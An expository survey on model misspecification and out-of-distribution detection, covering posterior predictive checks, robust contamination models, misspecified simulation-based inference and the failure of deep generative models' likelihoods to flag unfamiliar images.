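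In Gelman's second case, 990 of 1,000 values are missing. The analyst fills them in with simulations from the model, then checks the skewness of the whole set. Even if the ten real values are clearly skewed, the simulated values dominate the result, so the check almost never rejects the model. Gelman accepts that a recalibrated p-value would be better here, and he advises against statistics that depend heavily on values simulated from the model.

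His defense of the first case does not apply to the four readings near 50. There the fitted model predicts future readings anywhere from about −100 to 100, which is useless if they will all be close to 50. Testing the spread of the readings instead would reveal the problem without recalibration, because simulated sets of four readings typically scatter by tens of units and the real ones by 0.1. Using the data twice does the most harm when the analyst tests a feature the fit has adapted to. It hardly matters for the maximum of the 1,000 measurement errors, because the normal model has only two parameters to adjust.

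### Contamination or a wrong family

Peter Huber's contamination model of 1964 makes room for foreign observations in advance. It describes the distribution of the data as

F = (1 − ε)G + εH.

A share 1 − ε of the observations comes from a distribution G, which the analyst wants to learn about and usually assumes is normal. The remaining share ε, perhaps 1%, comes from another distribution H, which the analyst assumes nothing about.

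Even a 1% share of foreign observations can move the mean by any amount if they are extreme enough, but it can move the median by at most about 0.013 standard deviations of G. Huber's estimator is a compromise between the two. Its penalty grows with the square of an observation's distance from the estimate up to a threshold and only linearly beyond it, which limits how much any one observation can change the estimate. For 1% contamination, the best threshold is about 1.95 standard deviations.

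Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, argued that robust procedures always imply some unstated model, and that it is better to state it. Huber's penalty, for example, is the negative log-likelihood of a distribution that is normal in the middle and has exponential tails.

The data may not be enough to decide whether to discount the surprising points as foreign or choose a family that includes them. For example, the Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom exactly equals a mixture of 85% standard normal and 15% another distribution. One analyst could call the errors heavy-tailed and another could call them normal with 15% contamination, and both would predict the same data at any sample size. If they agreed beforehand that contamination could not exceed 5%, enough data would rule out the normal G. Impossibility results for OOD detection reflect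 a similar need to restrict what the foreign data can look like.

The choice matters less than it seems for estimating the center of the errors. When an analyst fits a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and unit scale, an observation at distance x from the center pulls on the estimate with force 4x/(3 + x²). The pull is greatest at x = 1.73 and then declines, so this family also discounts extreme points. The predictions differ because the Student t model still allows for another large error, while a forecast from G alone does not. The forecast from G is right only if the cause of the foreign observations will be absent in future.

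### Deleting outliers

Many analysts delete surprising points and refit the model. Suppose an analyst removes every measurement error beyond three fitted standard deviations, refits the normal distribution, and repeats until no point lies outside the limit. The first round removes about 14 of the 1,000 errors and reduces the standard deviation from 1.73 to 1.36. This tightens the limit, so more points fall outside it. By the end, the analyst has removed about 36 points and the standard deviation is 1.21.

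The remaining data look almost normal. Their kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is about 3.35, compared with 3 for a normal distribution and infinity for the true process. A check on the cleaned data would find little wrong, because the analyst used the model to decide which data to keep.

In new data, about 36 of every 1,000 errors lie more than three of the new standard deviations from the mean, and about 9 lie more than five away. If the analyst deletes these as well, the model will keep seeming to fit. Counting the deletions would reveal that the model is wrong, because 3.6% of the data exceed a limit that normal errors exceed only 0.27% of the time.

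The deleted points also contained much of the information about risk. On average, errors larger than five of the original standard deviations make up 0.3% of the data but account for a quarter of the variance. Deleting points is safer when the reason does not come from the model, for example when a thermometer is known to stick at 100.

### Faults that no check looks for

A check can detect only the faults that affect its statistic. If the analyst of the measurement errors had chosen the sample variance instead of the maximum, the p-value would have been about one half, because the fitted normal distribution matches the variance by construction. *Sampling inference, Bayes' inference and robustness in the advancement of learning* (Box, 1980) therefore reviews separate checks for correlation over time, for data that need transforming to another scale, and for "bad values".

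Gelman and colleagues recommend checking a model with several statistics, some chosen to suit the model's purpose. In one example, they estimate a population total from a random sample. Some reasonable-looking models fail a check on the sample total and estimate the population total poorly, but can estimate the population median very well. Someone who checked only the median would approve these models and then estimate the total poorly.

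More statistics cannot help test a model where there are no data, such as above x = 1 for a model trained on [0, 1]. Gelman and colleagues make this point about the decision to launch a space shuttle in cold weather, when the data came from launches at higher temperatures. They write that no statistical method could have tested the model at the lower temperature, and that the sensible course was to show the decision makers how much the answer varied between plausible models.

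## Experiments with simulators that are wrong in a known way

Scientists can often write a program that simulates a process without being able to calculate the probability of any particular output. An epidemic simulator, for example, turns an infection rate and a recovery rate into daily case counts, but calculating the likelihood of the real counts would mean summing over every possible chain of infections. *Simulation-based inference* estimates the parameters from simulations alone. One popular version, *neural posterior estimation*, has four steps:

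1. Draw many parameter values θ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with each θ to produce a data set x.
3. Train a neural network to turn x into a distribution q(θ | x), by minimizing the average of −log q(θ | x) over the simulated pairs.
4. Give the trained network the real observation, and take its output as the posterior.

With enough simulations and a flexible enough network, the network's output is close to the exact Bayesian posterior for any data the simulator is likely to produce. Training does not determine the output for other data. The review *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) notes that these methods commonly assume an accurate simulator and that real problems frequently violate this assumption. The real observation may then be unlike anything in the simulations, which makes it an OOD input to the network. In that case, the misspecification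 and the OOD failure are the same event. The error originates in the simulator, and the network may well be able to represent the right answer, but the simulations do not contain enough information to identify it.

Experimenters can introduce the error into the simulator themselves, so they know both what is wrong and what the network should have output. These experiments therefore provide the most direct evidence on how misspecification leads to out-of-distribution failure.

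### How far the posteriors go astray

Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022) ran the first benchmark of this kind in *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference*. Their simplest simulator draws 100 readings from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and standard deviation 1, then returns their mean and standard deviation. The prior for θ has mean 0 and standard deviation 5. To create a known mismatch with the simulator, they added noise with standard deviation σ to the readings in the "real" data.

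At σ = 2, the real readings have a standard deviation of about 2.24, while the largest standard deviation among 100,000 simulated data sets is about 1.3. This difference should not affect the inference, because under the simulator's assumptions only the mean of the readings carries information about θ. The exact posterior is centered very close to that mean, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

Cannon and colleagues tested neural posterior estimation and two related methods, whose networks estimate the likelihood or a ratio of probabilities instead of the posterior. Without a planted error, all three closely matched the exact posterior. At σ = 2, all three were highly inaccurate, and two placed θ in ranges that did not overlap. The drop in accuracy was similar when the team retrained the networks from other random starting points, but the errors were too unpredictable to correct for.

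This failure adds to the usual error from a wrong model. At σ = 2, the true standard error of the mean is 0.22, so even the exact posterior's 95% interval would cover θ only about 62% of the time. Cannon and colleagues compared each network with the exact posterior under the wrong model, so their results exclude that error and measure only the OOD failure.

The full benchmark used three simulators for which exact posteriors are available, with 50 observations at each of five levels of error, including zero. As the error grew, the networks' posteriors generally became more overconfident, and separately trained networks differed more from one another. One error imitated the spike in market volatility of February 2018. The simulator produces 100 successive returns on an asset, and the team multiplied 16 of them by a factor of 5 to 20. No method was satisfactory at every level of this error.

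More simulations helped in the toy problem. Neural posterior estimation is labeled "unusable" in the charts at three of the four levels of planted error with 1,000 simulations, at one level with 10,000, and at none with 100,000. None of the added simulations resembled the observation at σ = 2, so any improvement there came from better extrapolation, which is not guaranteed.

*Approximate Bayesian computation*, an older method that doesn't use a network, often did better. It runs many simulations, here 100,000, keeps the 1% closest to the observation, and uses their parameter values as the posterior. In the toy problem, its posteriors were cautious at every level of error. One likely reason is that it can only return parameter values whose simulations came near the data, so it cannot extrapolate as wildly as a network. However, the method was overconfident for the volatility spike.

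Cannon and colleagues also tried averaging networks trained from different random starting points. The simulations don't determine a network's output at the real observation, so the networks' outputs differ there, unlike lines fitted to the parabola, which all share the same error. Averaging helped in most settings, but some ensembles were more overconfident than their average member. Training for solutions that are insensitive to small changes in the weights improved results in some cases and made them worse in others.

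Every method did worse on the toy problem when it received the mean and standard deviation instead of the 100 readings. The standard deviation reveals the planted error, but it also causes errors in the network's output.

### Detecting the gap from learned summaries

In practice, a first network often compresses each data set into a short list of summaries, and a second turns them into a posterior. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, use these summaries as an anomaly detector. During training, they add a term to the loss that pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard normal distribution. They then measure how far the summaries of real data depart from those of simulated data, using the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

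MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2E[k(z, s)].

Here z and z′ are summaries of real data sets, s and s′ are summaries of simulated ones, and k measures similarity and is largest for identical summaries. The MMD is zero if the two distributions are the same. The analyst can set a threshold without examples of real errors by computing the MMD for many new batches of simulated data and taking the value that only 5% of them exceed.

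Schmitt and colleagues ran one test on a psychological model of reaction times, in which evidence for a choice builds up at random until it reaches a threshold. They replaced 10% of the observations with fast guesses, slow responses or both. They measured the error in the network's posterior as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between it and the posterior from a slower sampling method that uses no network.

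| Contamination | Posterior error | Discrepancy of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

In this test, the discrepancy was largest where the posterior was worst, but a larger discrepancy did not always mean a worse posterior. In another experiment, a network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 had to infer features of writing style. When it also received the digit's label, the discrepancy was 0.17 for extreme styles of familiar digits and 2.39 for the unfamiliar digit 8, yet the typical errors were almost equal, at 0.90 and 0.92. Both discrepancies were well above the normal value of 0.03, so an analyst would know that something was wrong, but not how large the errors were.

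Some errors barely change the summaries. In a simpler experiment, the network had to estimate two means from 100 pairs of readings. With two summaries, the detector caught a wrong prior but missed both a wrong variance and contamination of the readings. One would expect this if the summaries are close to the two sample averages. Across data sets, each average has a variance of 1.01 under the simulator, which rises only to 1.04 if the real readings have four times the assumed variance.

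With four summaries, the detector caught all these errors, but the posterior also became less accurate on the faulty data. With two, it missed some errors, but those did little damage. The same trade-off appeared in the toy problem of Cannon and colleagues, where the standard deviation made the error detectable but also made the network's output less accurate. Schmitt and colleagues therefore suggest using more summaries when the main goal is to detect errors and fewer when it is to get robust estimates.

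Even a complete set of summaries can fail to reveal a harmful error. Suppose the instrument in the toy problem adds 2 to every reading. The readings still follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and their average is well within the range the simulator produces, so the observation is not OOD. The network correctly computes the posterior under the simulator's model, but because that model omits the offset, the posterior is centered 2 units from the true θ, or 20 of its own standard deviations. The simulator is well-specified as a description of the readings, but it is wrong about how they relate to θ.

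The detector can also raise an alarm when the simulator is correct. Schmitt and colleagues count a wrong prior as misspecification because it also changes which data the network trains on. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) distinguishes misspecification from a *simulation gap*, which can arise even with a correct model if there are too few simulations to cover the model's range.

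Schmitt and colleagues also tested a model of the first months of COVID-19 in Germany. They trained the network on the full model and applied the detector to data from three simplified versions. With a single time series, it detected the missing "carrier" stage of infection 63% of the time and the missing government interventions 99.8% of the time. With five series, it detected every error almost every time. The detector did not flag the real German data from 1 March to 21 April 2020, and the team concluded that the model was well-specified for this period.

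That conclusion is too strong. Germany provides only one series, and with one series the test misses the lack of a carrier stage more than a third of the time. The planted errors were also the less worrying kind, because they removed features that the simulator had, whereas a real epidemic is more likely to have features that the simulator lacks.

### Many tests for local distortions

An alarm from learned summaries does not show which part of the data is wrong. Anau Montel, Alvey and Weniger (2024), in *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference*, instead ask the analyst to list possible faults and simulate each of them. Every fault is a random distortion of the simulator's output, such as a bump at a certain place in a time series. For distortion i, the test statistic is

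tᵢ(x) = −2 log [ p(x | simulator) / p(x | simulator with distortion i) ].

Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly, but a network trained to distinguish distorted from undistorted simulations learns their ratio. A large tᵢ is evidence for the corresponding distortion. A large sum of the tᵢ is evidence that the simulator is wrong in some way, perhaps through many small faults.

These statistics reduce to classical ones when the noise is normal, the sample is large, and each distortion is a fixed shape of unknown size that changing the simulator's parameters cannot reproduce. Then tᵢ equals, up to a constant, the square of the ratio of the distortion's estimated size to its standard error. This is the *matched filter*, a standard way to find a signal of known shape in noise, and it serves as an anomaly detector. If each distortion also affects only a single data point and the noise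 is independent, the sum of the tᵢ equals, up to a constant, the χ² statistic. This standard measure of overall fit is the same total of scaled squared misses that revealed the misfit in the brain scan.

The two kinds of test catch different faults. Suppose a series has 100 points and one of them lies four standard deviations from the model's prediction. Under a correct model, only about 0.6% of such series would contain a point that far out. If the other points scatter normally, χ² is about 115, and it would be higher than that about 14% of the time under a correct model. If instead an unmodeled effect shifts every point by 0.6 standard deviations, up or down, no single point stands out, but χ² rises to about 136, which it would exceed only 1% of the time under a correct model.

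Running many tests produces false alarms. With 303 independent tests, a correct simulator would give at least one p-value below 0.001 in 26% of data sets. Neighboring tests overlap, so the true rate is lower and hard to derive. Anau Montel and colleagues estimate it by running all the tests on many data sets from the undistorted simulator and recording the smallest p-value in each. The *global p-value* is the share of these data sets whose smallest p-value is no larger than that of the real data.

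Their worked example is a noisy wave measured at 100 points. They ran 300 local tests for bumps of three widths, and one summed test for each width. When they added a bump 21 points wide, the most significant local test had the right width and position. When they added many small distortions of that width, the summed tests identified the right width.

They also applied the method to GW150914, the first gravitational wave that physicists detected. After fitting a standard model of the signal, they tested 102 time steps of data from one detector for distortions one or eleven steps wide. They found no significant anomaly, with global p-values of a few tenths, and processing the data differently did not change this. Since nobody had added a known distortion to these data, the result does not show how large a distortion would have to be for the tests to catch it.

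Anau Montel and colleagues describe their approach as "if you can simulate it, you can test for it", but the analyst still has to think of the fault first. The tests also have little power against a fault that a change in the parameters can reproduce. In the wave example, the simulator has an adjustable offset, so the analysis would fit a small constant error in the instrument as part of the signal.

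### Repairs and their assumptions

The simplest repair is to add noise to the simulator so that the training data cover a wider range. This works only if the modeler can roughly guess what kind of disturbance the real data contain. *Misspecification-robust Sequential Neural Likelihood for Simulation-based Inference* (2023) mentions the advice to add noise, but develops a method that detects the misspecification and corrects for it at the same time.

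Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*, model the difference between real and simulated data explicitly. As the review post *Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference* describes, the method uses an error model to infer what the data would have been without the error, and gives the result to the network. A typical error model assumes that each summary is either almost right or possibly far off. In the toy problem, this method would keep the mean and replace the standard deviation of 2.24 with a value near 1. The network would then return roughly the exact posterior, which would remove the OOD failure. But the error from the wrong model would remain, with the posterior's standard deviation of 0.1 still less than half the true standard error.

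The method did well on several artificial examples, including an epidemic simulator that ignores delays in reporting weekend cases. It can also show which summaries are wrong. According to the review post, it needs a suitable error model, takes more computation, and works best when the data have few dimensions.

Another approach is to learn summaries that ignore the error. Huang, Bharti and colleagues proposed in 2023 to train the summary network with a penalty on the MMD between real and simulated summaries. In the toy problem, such a network could learn to drop the standard deviation. The method assumes that the simulator reproduces some feature of the data that is informative about the parameters. If the penalty is too strong, the summaries lose their information and the posterior reverts to the prior.

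Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025), in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, tested two methods that align summaries in this way. Alignment reduced the damage from noise and other effects missing from the simulator, but could fail when the prior was wrong. They could not replicate the robustness to a shift in the prior mean that Huang and colleagues had reported for their method, and they point out that this claim was based on a single observation.

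A variant of the toy problem shows why. Suppose the readings average 30, which the simulator almost never produces because the prior has a standard deviation of 5. If θ really is 30 and only the prior is wrong, the exact posterior is centered at 29.99, and a network that discards the average loses the information it needs to estimate θ. If the instrument has added 30 to every reading, discarding the average is sensible, but we can't tell from the readings alone which case applies.

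In *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration*, Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues (2025) reduce the error from misspecification with a small calibration set of real observations whose true parameters have been measured. Their method, RoPE, first uses this set to adjust the summary network to real data. It then matches real observations to simulated ones by *optimal transport*, which pairs points from two collections so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. The posterior for a real observation is a weighted average of the posteriors for its simulated matches. As the number of simulations grows, this average approaches the prior, so the user has to balance caution against precision.

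Calibration can also detect the instrument that adds 2 to every reading, because when θ is known, the average reading would be about 20 standard errors too high. Without known values of θ, a single data set from this instrument looks normal, so the other repairs would have nothing to correct.

*Inductive Domain Transfer in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (Senouf et al., 2025) combines calibration and matching in a single network that also uses real observations whose parameters are unknown. Senouf et al. report that it matches or exceeds RoPE on synthetic and real tasks, including estimating medical biomarkers. In their comparison, alignment without a calibration set failed completely under significant misspecification. However, their method became less confident as the calibration set grew, and they suggest that training then relied more on the measured parameters and less on the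 matching.

*MA-SBI* (2026) replaces measured parameters with text describing the conditions under which the data arose. It was nearly as accurate as an ideal reference method on four of five benchmarks. However, the planted errors suited it well, because each was one of four fixed shifts in the simulator's output and the text described which one applied. A scientist who could describe a real error that precisely might be able to add it to the simulator instead.

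### Planted errors and real ones

Cannon and colleagues deliberately chose simple errors, such as added noise. Networks failed even under these mild and convenient conditions, which is enough to show that they can fail. But a detector or repair that works on such errors may not work elsewhere, since real errors may take a form that the experimenter did not think of. Success is especially weak evidence when the planted error has the form that the repair assumes.

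The experiments are also hard to compare. *Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference* reports that papers define misspecification differently and lack common test problems, although Wehenkel and colleagues reused some of Ward and colleagues' tasks. Real data with measured parameters provide a better test, because nobody designed the error. But many fields that rely on simulators, such as cosmology, may have no such measurements.

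## Experiments with generative models used to detect unfamiliar data

A detector that flags inputs with high surprise, −log P(x), needs a good estimate of P, the distribution of normal data. For images, *deep generative models* seemed to offer one. These are neural networks that learn the distribution of a collection of images and can produce new images like them. Several kinds also give the probability density of any image, and researchers expected unfamiliar images to get a low density. Experiments in 2018 showed that unfamiliar images often get a high density instead.

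### House numbers in a model of animals and vehicles

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. They report density in *bits per dimension*, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, here 3,072 (32 × 32 pixels in three colors). A lower score means a higher density. Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, found nearly the same result with a related model, RealNVP.

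| Model | Training images | Score on new images of the same kind | Score on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN) |
| RealNVP | CIFAR-10 | 3.48 | 2.44 (SVHN) |
| Glow | FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |
| RealNVP | FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.92 | 1.74 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

Glow, trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, assigns higher densities on average to SVHN's photographs of house numbers. The difference is about 1.075 bits for each of an image's 3,072 values, so an image with the average log density for SVHN has about 10⁹⁹⁴ times the density of one with the average for CIFAR-10. A detector that flags low densities would therefore flag the familiar photographs first.

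Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same reversal in two other types of model. It was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. Images of a solid color got the highest density. A model trained on house numbers gave images of animals and vehicles a lower density than house numbers, so the reversal did not occur in the other direction.

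### A family that is too small

Song and colleagues argue that one should expect such reversals from a misspecified model, and give a one-dimensional example. Half the data come from a normal distribution with mean −1 and half from another with mean 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model can only be a single normal distribution, so the best fit has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.

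| Point | True density | Density under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 × 10⁻²² | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.24 |

The point 0 practically never occurs, yet it has the highest density under the model. If an engineer sets the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of normal data, the detector flags points more than about 1.16 from zero and accepts all points closer than that, including 0.

A model can score well on held-out data and still have this fault. The score is the average surprise, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the true distribution. That entropy is unknown for a collection of photographs, so nobody can tell how much of the score is divergence.

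For images, the best evidence against a model family comes from Nalisnick and colleagues' analysis of a simplified version of Glow. They approximated its log-density by a quadratic function around the average image. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have roughly the same average, but pixel values vary less in SVHN. Under the approximation, the dataset that varies less gets the higher density for any setting of the parameters, so no amount of training would help. Consistent with this, making images from both datasets grayer, which reduces the variation, raised their density.

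Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is crude. It gives the log-density a single peak at the average image, much like the normal distribution fitted to two-peaked data, but a more flexible model need not have that shape. The difference in variation also seems too small to explain the full gap of 1.075 bits, since it would account for only about 0.13 bits in a model that treats pixels as independent and normally distributed. Most of the gap probably comes from how the model relates pixels to one another.

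### Models of texture

Glow and RealNVP are *normalizing flows*. They convert an image into numbers that should look like draws from a standard normal distribution, using a series of reversible steps. In each step, a network looks at some of the pixels and changes the others by the rule

new value = (old value + t) × eˢ,

where the network calculates t and s from the pixels it can see. The log-density of the image is the log-density of the final numbers plus the sum of all the s values. A large s therefore raises the density, but only if t nearly cancels the old value. Otherwise the rule magnifies what is left into a number that is improbable under a standard normal distribution. So an image gets a high density when the network can predict the hidden pixels accurately.

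In RealNVP, many steps hide every other pixel in a checkerboard pattern and predict the hidden pixels from the visible ones. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that this requires little knowledge of what the image shows, because a hidden pixel usually has about the same color as its visible neighbors. A network trained only on clothing could predict the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well. When the team hid the whole bottom half of the image instead, one step stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next used it to reconstruct the top half, even for digits.

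A very simple model of texture reproduces the main findings. It describes only the difference between neighboring pixels, using a normal distribution with mean zero. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 20 gray levels in rough images and 5 in smooth ones. The average scores, in bits per pixel, are then as follows.

| Training images | Score on rough images | Score on smooth images |
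|---|---|---|
| Rough | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Smooth | 15.2 | 4.4 |

The model trained on rough images gives better scores to smooth ones, because their neighboring pixels are easier to predict. The model trained on smooth images gives rough ones far worse scores. This matches the results for CIFAR-10 and the smoother images of SVHN, where models trained on CIFAR-10 score SVHN images better than CIFAR-10 images, but models trained on SVHN score CIFAR-10 images worse.

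To test their explanation, Kirichenko and colleagues made it harder for RealNVP to copy information from neighboring pixels by forcing each network to compress its input into a short list of numbers. The model trained on clothing then gave clothing a higher density than digits. For the model trained on celebrity faces, the gap shrank, but house numbers still had a slightly higher density than faces.

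They also replaced the pixels with 1,792 features from an image classifier, which describe the content of an image better. A common measure of detection is the *AUC*, the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher density than a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With these features, models trained on faces or house numbers had an AUC close to 1 on the unfamiliar collections. The AUC was only 0.73 for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, though still a large improvement on the reversal. The classifier had learned from ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, so the detector no longer relied on the normal data alone.

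### High density with low probability

The *typical-set* explanation starts from the observation that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never seems to generate house numbers, although it gives them a high density. A region's probability is its density multiplied by its volume, and in many dimensions the volume can matter far more.

A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the center, about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at a typical sample. But nearly all samples lie about 55 units from the center, the square root of 3,072, because there is so much more volume at that distance. An observation at the exact center would therefore be very unusual despite its high density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose that images of house numbers occupy a similar position in a model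 of CIFAR-10.

Their test flags images whose surprise is too low as well as those whose surprise is too high. For a batch of M images, it compares the average surprise with that of the training images, H, and flags the batch if

| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H | > ε.

The test's threshold, ε, is set using familiar images held out of training. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten. It also flagged about 1% of familiar batches.

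The test fails when the model assigns similar likelihoods to familiar and unfamiliar images. When PixelCNN, a model that predicts pixels one at a time, was trained on images of clothing, the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 images from NotMNIST, a collection of letters. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, the test could not distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from faces, even in batches of 200.

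Song and colleagues also use batches, but their method changes the model's calculations. Many networks rescale their internal values using an average and a spread taken from the training data. When RealNVP uses the current batch's average and spread instead, the score of CIFAR-10 rises only from 3.48 to 3.51, while that of SVHN rises from 2.44 to 11.10. Batches help because they provide repeated evidence, but Kirichenko and colleagues object that in most applications, inputs do not arrive in batches that are either entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar.

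### The case for blaming the model

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the typical-set explanation makes an implausible assumption about the data. If the high density a model assigns to house numbers is correct, enough draws from the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 would eventually include one. They find it more likely that the true distribution never produces house numbers and that the model's density there is an error. They admit that nobody can test their own assumption.

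They also question what is special about the typical set. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time. In 100 flips, the most probable single sequence is 100 heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. The typical set contains only sequences with close to 75 heads, so it excludes the all-heads sequence. But if we swap one of its sequences for the all-heads sequence, we get a set of the same size with a higher total probability. So the typical set's small size and high probability can't be the reason to call 100 heads an anomaly. A better reason is that a coin with two heads would explain the result, but this relies on a specific alternative to the 75% coin.

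In one experiment, a less accurate density model was slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images. Researchers treated a large Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution, so that they knew the exact density. They drew 40,000 images from it and briefly trained a smaller Glow on them. On new images from the large model, the small one scored 3.67 bits per dimension, where lower is better, compared with 3.45 for the true density. Yet it separated these images from celebrity faces with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density.

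Zhang and colleagues see this as an odd consequence of letting the familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap. No test can perfectly separate overlapping distributions, but the overlap need not matter much in practice. In Song and colleagues' example, the two normal distributions give every point some density, including 0, but the true density at 0 is low enough to make it an obvious anomaly. House numbers might likewise have a tiny but nonzero true density.

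Zhang and colleagues also explain how a model can generate good images and still fail as a detector. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and another 10,000 images never occur. A model assigns 99% of the probability evenly to the real images and 1% evenly to the impossible ones. Each impossible image then has a probability of 10⁻⁶, higher than the 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ of each real image. This error lowers the average log-likelihood by only 0.01. If there are only 100 impossible images, assigning them 0.01% of the probability is enough to make each one more probable than a real image, and the average log-likelihood falls by 0.0001.

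On this view, the typicality test works because it corrects for the model's error, as it does with the two-peaked data. Under the fitted normal distribution, the average surprise is 1.42 and the surprise at 0 is 0.92. A two-sided test that flags 5% of the two-peaked data accepts only points between about 0.79 and 1.18 from zero, so it correctly flags 0. The model's high density at 0 is an error, since the true density there is close to zero. The test's success on house numbers is therefore no evidence that their high density is correct.

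### A bad family or bad training

Zhang and colleagues use "estimation error" to cover both misspecification and a failure of training to find a good member of the model family. To test whether the family was the source of the error, they trained PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, to raise the density it assigned to images of clothing while lowering the density it assigned to handwritten digits.

| Training | Average log-likelihood of new clothing images | AUC against digits |
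|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −1,550 | 0.097 |
| With digits as negative examples | −1,562 | 1.000 |

Kirichenko and colleagues obtained similar results with RealNVP, including for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. These families therefore contain models that rank the collections correctly, but ordinary training does not find them. The experiments don't show that the families contain the true distribution, so the models may still be misspecified. The retrained PixelCNN++ also fits clothing images slightly worse, so the best-fitting model in its family may still rank the collections in the wrong order. The training used examples of the images the models were meant to detect, and such examples are not available for an unknown anomaly.

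The log-likelihoods suggest why ordinary training misses the better members of the model family. If a model puts 1% of its probability on digits, moving that 1% to clothing raises the average log-likelihood by about 0.01, whereas ordinary training runs from different random starting points varied by about 6. Removing the error therefore improves the training objective by almost nothing, and the usual held-out score would not reveal the error.

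Kirichenko and colleagues prove a related result for a finite training set. For any density model, there is another with the same density at every training image and an arbitrarily high density at any finite set of other images. Both models have the same training likelihood, so the network's design and the training procedure determine which other images receive the extra density. This is ignorance rather than misspecification, since in a well-specified family the extra density would disappear with unlimited data.

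### Images that can vary in fewer ways

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) attributes the small probability in the high-density regions to their low *local intrinsic dimension*, which is roughly the number of independent ways an image can vary while remaining the same kind of image. Smooth, simple images can vary in fewer ways than detailed ones, so they occupy a much thinner region. If one region is half as wide as another in each of 3,072 directions, its volume is smaller by a factor of about 10⁹²⁵. A model can then give the smaller region an enormous density and still almost never generate an image from it.

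The paper's detector accepts an image only if both its density and its estimated intrinsic dimension are high enough. This worked much better than using density alone. The paper also applied the detector to *diffusion models*, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Diffusion models' estimates of intrinsic dimension differ greatly from those of established methods, but the detector probably only needs the estimates to rank images correctly.

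These results support the claim that the high-density regions contain little probability, but both sides of the typical-set dispute accept that claim. The results do not show whether the high density is a property of the real photographs or an error in the model.

### Blind spots of a perfect density model

Even a detector that knows the true distribution of normal data can fail. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any score calculated from a single observation, there is an unfamiliar distribution on which the detector does no better than guessing. They assume that different observations can share a score. The relative frequencies of observations with the same score can then change without changing the distribution of scores.

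Suppose the normal data are pairs of independent standard normal numbers, and the score is their density, which depends only on the distance from the point (0, 0). If a fault forces both numbers in each pair to have the same sign but leaves their sizes unchanged, the scores don't change. A single faulty pair also looks ordinary. But in normal data, ten pairs in a row would all have matching signs only once in 1,024 times, so someone who sees a batch can notice the fault.

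The theorem does not imply that any one unfamiliar distribution escapes every detector. If a different fault makes the two numbers equal, the density score can still miss it, but a detector that checks the difference between the two would catch it. Choosing a detector requires some idea of which faults matter.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the ranking of observations by density also depends on the units or coordinates used to record them. If z = f(x) is a reversible transformation of x, then

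density of z = density of x ÷ |f′(x)|,

because stretching a region spreads its probability over more space.

Suppose wind speed v ranges from 0 to 1 with probability density 2v, so that strong winds are more common. A speed of 0.9 then has nine times the density of 0.1. The power in the wind is proportional to v³, and the probability density of power is proportional to 1/v. If power is recorded instead of speed, a wind of speed 0.1 therefore has nine times the density of one of speed 0.9. Suppose two detectors have the same information and use exact densities, and each flags the 5% of observations with the lowest density. The one based on speed flags winds with speeds below 0.22, and the one based on power flags winds with speeds above 0.97.

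Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable transformation can give every observation almost any density. Another transformation can swap the densities of an ordinary observation and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Converting the data to a standard normal distribution, as a flow does, therefore does not guarantee that density will distinguish anomalies from ordinary observations.

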